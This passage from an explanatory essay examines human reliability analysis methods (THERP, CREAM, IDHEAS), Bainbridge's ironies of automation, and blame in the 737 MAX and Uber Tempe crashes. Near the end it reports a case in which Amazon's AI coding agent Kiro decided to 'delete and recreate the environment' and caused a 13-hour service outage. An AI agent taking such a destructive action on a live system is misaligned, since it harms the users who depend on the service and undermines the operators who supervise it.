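The two versions of CREAM also often disagree. Bedford and Bayley checked whether, for a given set of ratings, all 13 probabilities from the extended method fell within the range from the basic method. All 13 did in less than 1% of cases. This is a strict test, because a single failure type outside the range is enough to fail it, and almost 70% of the individual probabilities fell inside. They concluded that the basic ranges were too narrow, even though these ranges are already too wide to settle most engineering decisions. They add that Hollnagel offered his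 numbers as plausible, not definitive.

"Failures without errors", which Hollnagel published with Yushi Fujita in 2004, described a way to calculate an average failure rate directly from ratings of the conditions, without using error. By 2005 he was arguing that analysts should look for variation in the context instead of measuring the error probability of individual actions. This approach fits his theory better than extended CREAM does, but it still requires data on how often people fail under given conditions, and those data are as scarce as data on misread graphs.

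In a 2012 note in *CREAM*, added to an introduction he had written about ten years earlier, Hollnagel called the CREAM method "obsolete" for three reasons. It looks at how actions fail, when it should look at how performance varies. It covers only the people, who are one part of the system. And it indirectly supports the concept of "error", although he complains that nobody seems to have noticed that it doesn't really. He also describes the idea of reliable or unreliable cognitive processes as a product of PRA thinking.

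Hollnagel rejected CREAM because it no longer fitted his view of safety, not because it made bad predictions. By then he preferred FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which he says CREAM could have been if he had known more. An analyst uses FRAM to map how the activities in a system depend on each other and how ordinary variation in one can affect the rest. It does not produce the failure probability that a PRA needs, so Hollnagel has in effect stopped trying to supply one.

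### Testing the predictions

THERP's defenders have some evidence that its numbers are roughly right. Kelly and Boring told their NRC students that it "validates as well or better than any other technique". Barry Kirwan and colleagues reported the best-known test in 1997. Thirty British practitioners estimated 30 error probabilities whose real values the researchers already knew. Ten used THERP, and the rest used HEART or JHEDI. Across the three methods, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the real value and 38% were within a factor of 3.

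Practitioners estimated the probabilities much better than they could have by guessing, which counts against any claim that human error probabilities are meaningless. But the results for zero and complete dependence in the leak example also differ by a factor of 10, so the test doesn't show that THERP can support finer distinctions than that. Real error rates are also easiest to measure for things people do often, whereas Hollnagel's strongest criticisms concern rare emergencies.

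Later studies used emergencies. In the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 operator crews at Halden handled simulated accidents, including a burst steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater. Teams of analysts had predicted the results using a range of methods, including CREAM. No method predicted consistently well, and analysts often failed to foresee what would make a task difficult for the crews. In a follow-up study at an American plant, several teams used the same method but reached different answers. Hollnagel was right that analysts need to understand the situation better, but replacing THERP with a newer method did not reliably give them that understanding.

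### Whether HRA blames anyone

Some HRA specialists think the dispute is mostly about a word. Bye (2024), in *Human Success*, argues that HRA predicts how a situation will set people up to succeed or fail, and does not assign blame. Bye defines human error as the failure of an event that involves human actions. If operators need more time than they have, an analyst will give them a high human error probability, even though they could do nothing about the lack of time.

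Bye points out that an analyst who calculates a 10% chance of failure has also calculated a 90% chance of success, and suggests that the field could talk about "human success" instead. He says this would not change the analysis of operators responding to an accident, but it might give outsiders a better idea of what HRA is for. He is less sure about maintenance, where an analyst can search for the few ways to get a job wrong more easily than for the many ways to get it right.

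This is a convincing answer to the charge of blame, at least for predictions, because nobody has done anything yet when the analyst of the leak writes down 5.3%. Bye agrees that investigations after an accident are different, and that looking only for errors can easily lead to blame. But his argument does not address Hollnagel's technical objections. An analyst who restated the 5.3% chance of error as a 94.7% chance of success would still have divided the task into four parts, looked up an error probability for each and doubled it for stress.

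Bye also says that HRA already looks for the variability that Hollnagel's followers care about. This is more true of some methods than others. An analyst using ATHEANA, which the NRC developed, searches for ways an accident could depart from what operators expect, and for situations that would make a wrong action look right. Idaho National Laboratory describes ATHEANA's basic premise as the idea that people behave rationally even when their reasons are mistaken. In the THERP calculation above, by contrast, the analyst considered only departures from the procedure.

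### What regulators use

The NRC has used several methods side by side. Kelly and Boring listed four in 2009: THERP, its simplified version, ATHEANA and SPAR-H. NRC analysts use SPAR-H in their risk models of American plants. SPAR-H has eight performance shaping factors, including the time available and the quality of the procedures, but its developers derived its error probabilities from THERP, so the older figures remain in use even when analysts don't consult the THERP handbook.

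The NRC's newer method is IDHEAS, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System. Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017) developed an early version with the American power industry's research institute. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) sets out a version for wider use, and a shorter version for assessing events and conditions at plants followed in 2022. The analyst considers how people might fail to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do, act or coordinate with other teams. IDHEAS therefore covers diagnosis and decisions much more fully than THERP's tables do.

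IDHEAS still produces a human error probability. The NRC has compiled data for it from plant operations, simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement, a wider base than Swain and Guttmann had. The treatment of dependence has changed much less. Yang and Park reported in July 2026 that the proposed replacements for THERP's formulas were still largely at the research stage, so an analyst estimating how much a colleague's check reduces the chance of error will probably still choose from THERP's five levels of dependence.

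## Blaming the person who supervises an automated system

In highly automated workplaces, people often check the work of a machine. If the machine fails and the person watching it doesn't step in, it is easy to call the result human error. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (2024), Hollnagel and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argue that designers contribute to such failures by treating people as machine parts. The word "ironies" comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who used it in 1983 for the ways automation can enlarge the problems it is supposed to solve.

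### Treating the user as a machine

Hollnagel and Dekker describe a machine as a finite state automaton with a set of internal states, a set of inputs it can recognise and a set of outputs. One rule determines its next state from its present state and the input, and another determines its output from the same two things. If a user does something the rules don't cover, the machine does nothing or goes to a default state. It may also register the input as a different one and do something nobody intended.

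In an invented example, one button both starts and stops a pump. The pump is slow to start, so an operator presses the button again to make sure, and the controller registers a command to stop. The second press is a sensible action that the designer did not foresee, though an investigator could call it an error.

The operator's next action also depends on what the machine displays. The designer has to assume that the operator will read each display as intended and respond with one of the expected inputs. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that this treats the user, like the machine, as a finite state automaton. People interpret a display in light of whatever else is happening, and no designer can list every interpretation.

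They mention that some people blamed the users after an earlier accident, a 2009 Turkish Airlines crash. Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe what happened. A Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam with a faulty radar altimeter, an instrument that measures height above the ground. The crew knew about the fault, which did not affect flying by hand. They did not realise that the autothrottle, which controls engine power, was using the faulty readings. It reduced power too far, and the aircraft stalled.

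The cockpit display showed the same message for two different autothrottle behaviours, and the crew would have expected the one that did not occur. In automata terms, two internal states had the same output, so the crew could not tell from the message alone which state the machine was in. Boeing had advised against using the affected autothrottle for landing if an altimeter had failed before the flight. But Boeing did not consider the fault a safety hazard, so it did not address the problem with training or extra alerts.

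Fixed inputs and outputs can sometimes help. Two separate messages would have removed the ambiguity at Amsterdam, and a machine that blocks a dangerous command can save lives. The argument is most useful as advice to designers to find out how people will interpret a display.

### The work that automation leaves behind

Hollnagel calls a related mistake the "substitution principle", the assumption that a new device will have only its intended effects and leave everything else unchanged. The assumption is roughly true of replacing a light bulb. Hollnagel and Dekker say it generally holds only when the parts of a system do not interact and do not wear appreciably. They find the same assumption behind the lists that engineers have used since 1951 to divide work between people and machines. Paul Fitts, who had studied "pilot errors" in the 1940s, proposed the original list.

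Much of the explanation of what goes wrong comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge imagines a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator then has to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which usually includes monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

An operator who rarely controls the process by hand gets worse at it. Yet when the automation fails, something unusual is probably happening, so the operator needs more skill than usual, and also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over without warning doesn't have that time.

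Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot reliably notice changes for more than about half an hour when they are watching something on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company has installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, a person cannot easily tell when one of those decisions is wrong.

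The remedies Bainbridge discussed included alarms, simulator practice and regular spells of manual control. She did not oppose automation in general, and for failures that develop within a few seconds she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

Hollnagel and Dekker extend the idea of irony to training, procedures and design. They say that designers rely on an imaginary worker who follows the rules most of the time but becomes creative when the rules don't cover a situation. Designers need this creativity to make up for what they failed to foresee, even while they try to reduce variation in how people work.

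### The Boeing 737 MAX

Hollnagel and Dekker's main recent example is the pair of fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes in October 2018 and March 2019. They write that Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no training for the new model. Boeing had added software to smooth out differences from the earlier models so that regulators would certify the MAX. In both crashes, the software took over and forced the nose down. Hollnagel and Dekker, citing a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee and other sources, write that nobody had told pilots or airlines that the software existed.

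Boeing's position on training assumed that an airline could substitute a new 737 for an old one without changing the pilots' work. The software was supposed to make that true, but it also created an emergency that pilots had never practised. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that nobody in the cockpit could have imagined the work needed to save the aircraft.

This is a good reason not to stop at "pilot error", but their account is brief. They say some people blamed the users, without naming anyone, and they do not examine what either crew did. Their view that the pilots had little chance is therefore plausible but not demonstrated. Boeing also told airlines about the software after the first crash, so secrecy explains the first crash better than the second.

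### The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe

Hollnagel and Dekker do not discuss the next case, but it is a harder test of their argument because the operator was plainly not doing her job. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

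| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It returns to unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
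| 1.2 | It predicts a bicycle in the car's path, and a one-second pause in braking begins |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for such pedestrians, which left the operator to do what the engineers had not automated, as in Bainbridge's account.

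Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, not merely to make it less severe.

The engineers had also limited how hard the car could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly the braking could build up (5 metres per second cubed). At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. The software predicted the collision only 1.2 seconds ahead, so the car could not have reached full braking even without the pause. Bainbridge thought a human backup was not enough for fast failures like this one.

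The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but in track tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard car also either avoided hitting a dummy pedestrian or slowed down significantly.

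Vasquez had been streaming a television show for the entire trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in about the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data did not support this. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers later said she had been looking at an Uber messaging program on a work phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat.

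The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

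Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching the road, so "operator error" is part of the explanation. But the Volvo's own braking might well have saved Herzberg too if it had been active. Asking what would have prevented the death therefore does not single out Vasquez's inattention as the cause.

The label also does not explain why Vasquez was not watching. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention is only a small part of the answer, because the show began before the car reached a public road. The NTSB described such prolonged distraction as typical of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system that rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself.

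Uber's managers may have become complacent as well. About five months before the crash, they reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, after a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called both this decision and Vasquez's phone use "automation complacency" in a statement attached to the report. A second person could have spotted Herzberg and might have discouraged Vasquez from watching television.

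Uber also had reason to know that operators were using their phones. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retraining nine and firing nine. An investigator who looked no further than Vasquez's phone use would miss this pattern.

After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed cameras that triggered an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause, and none of these changes depended on finding more self-disciplined operators.

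### Amazon and "user error"

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes that led to a 13-hour interruption the previous December. According to an account of the story carried by the American radio station WIXX, Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

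Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected a single cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual change.

If the *Financial Times* account is accurate, the disruption would not have happened without Kiro's decision. Amazon may well be right that it also required the wrong permissions, but both can be causes, so evidence of "user error" does not establish that the cause was "not AI."

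Amazon's comparison with other tools also comes close to the substitution principle. An engineer with too much access can indeed delete something important by hand. Whether an AI agent with the same access is more or less likely to do so depends on how the agent behaves, and calling the event user error doesn't answer that question.

Hollnagel and Dekker's point about fixed inputs is less helpful here. An agent like Kiro can work out its own steps, so its supervisor has more trouble predicting what it will do than finding an input it will accept. Bainbridge's worry about monitoring applies more directly, because an engineer who lets an agent make changes has to judge decisions they did not make.

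An AWS spokesperson told TechRadar that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it can take (*Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*). The company had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, a sensible change that, like Uber's second operator, reduces the harm one person's mistake can do.

### Explanation, accountability and liability

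Explaining an event, deciding who should answer for it and establishing legal liability are different tasks. The NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages. People still use its findings to assign blame. Newsday, for example, changed the NTSB's "probable cause" to "main cause" when it reported Vasquez's sentencing.

Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from another Arizona county, reviewed the case because the local office had previously worked with Uber. In a letter to that office, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

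Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, as Meyer (2019) reported in *Fortune*. The lack of criminal charges against Uber does not show that it played no part in the death, because a prosecutor has to prove a particular offence against a particular defendant. An investigator can ask about anything that made the death more likely.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they had limited control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The term only partly fits Vasquez, since she controlled whether she watched television.

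The best objection to dropping the word "error" is that investigators who discuss only complacency and safety culture may excuse a reckless choice and make individual duties harder to see. Prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Vasquez had three weeks of training, and Uber prohibited phone use. Hollnagel and Dekker invite this objection when they write that curiosity can replace judgement about how people should work. Curiosity is a good way to learn about ordinary work, but Herzberg's family could reasonably want a judgement as well.

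One reply is that people can be held accountable for the parts of the work they controlled. Vasquez controlled whether she looked at a phone, so she should answer for that. Uber's managers decided how many people sat in the car, how often supervisors checked the recordings and whether the Volvo's own braking stayed on, so they should answer for those decisions. Holding the managers accountable does not excuse Vasquez. 12News reported that her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, made a similar point in court, saying that responsibility involved everybody, including the state, Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg.

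Brady's description of the job was also too simple. Uber required operators to watch the road and the automated system, keep their hands and a foot ready to take over, and record unusual events on a tablet. These duties matter when judging Uber, which designed the job, but they don't excuse Vasquez, who was not using the tablet when the car hit Herzberg.

People who stop using the word "error" can still use words such as "reckless" or "negligent". "Error" is a poor word for holding people accountable because it covers both a pilot who doesn't understand hidden software and an operator who chooses to watch television. A court can distinguish them by asking what each person knew and what they could have done differently.

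A harder problem for this reply is that control inside a company is often spread across many people. One manager may remove the second operator, another may neglect the recordings, and an engineer may switch off the emergency braking, each assuming that the other safeguards will work. The company can then have far more control than the operator, even though no single decision looks as bad as watching television at the wheel. Similarly, the AWS user who set the wrong permissions should answer for that mistake, and Amazon should answer for letting one person's mistake reach a live system without a mandatory review.
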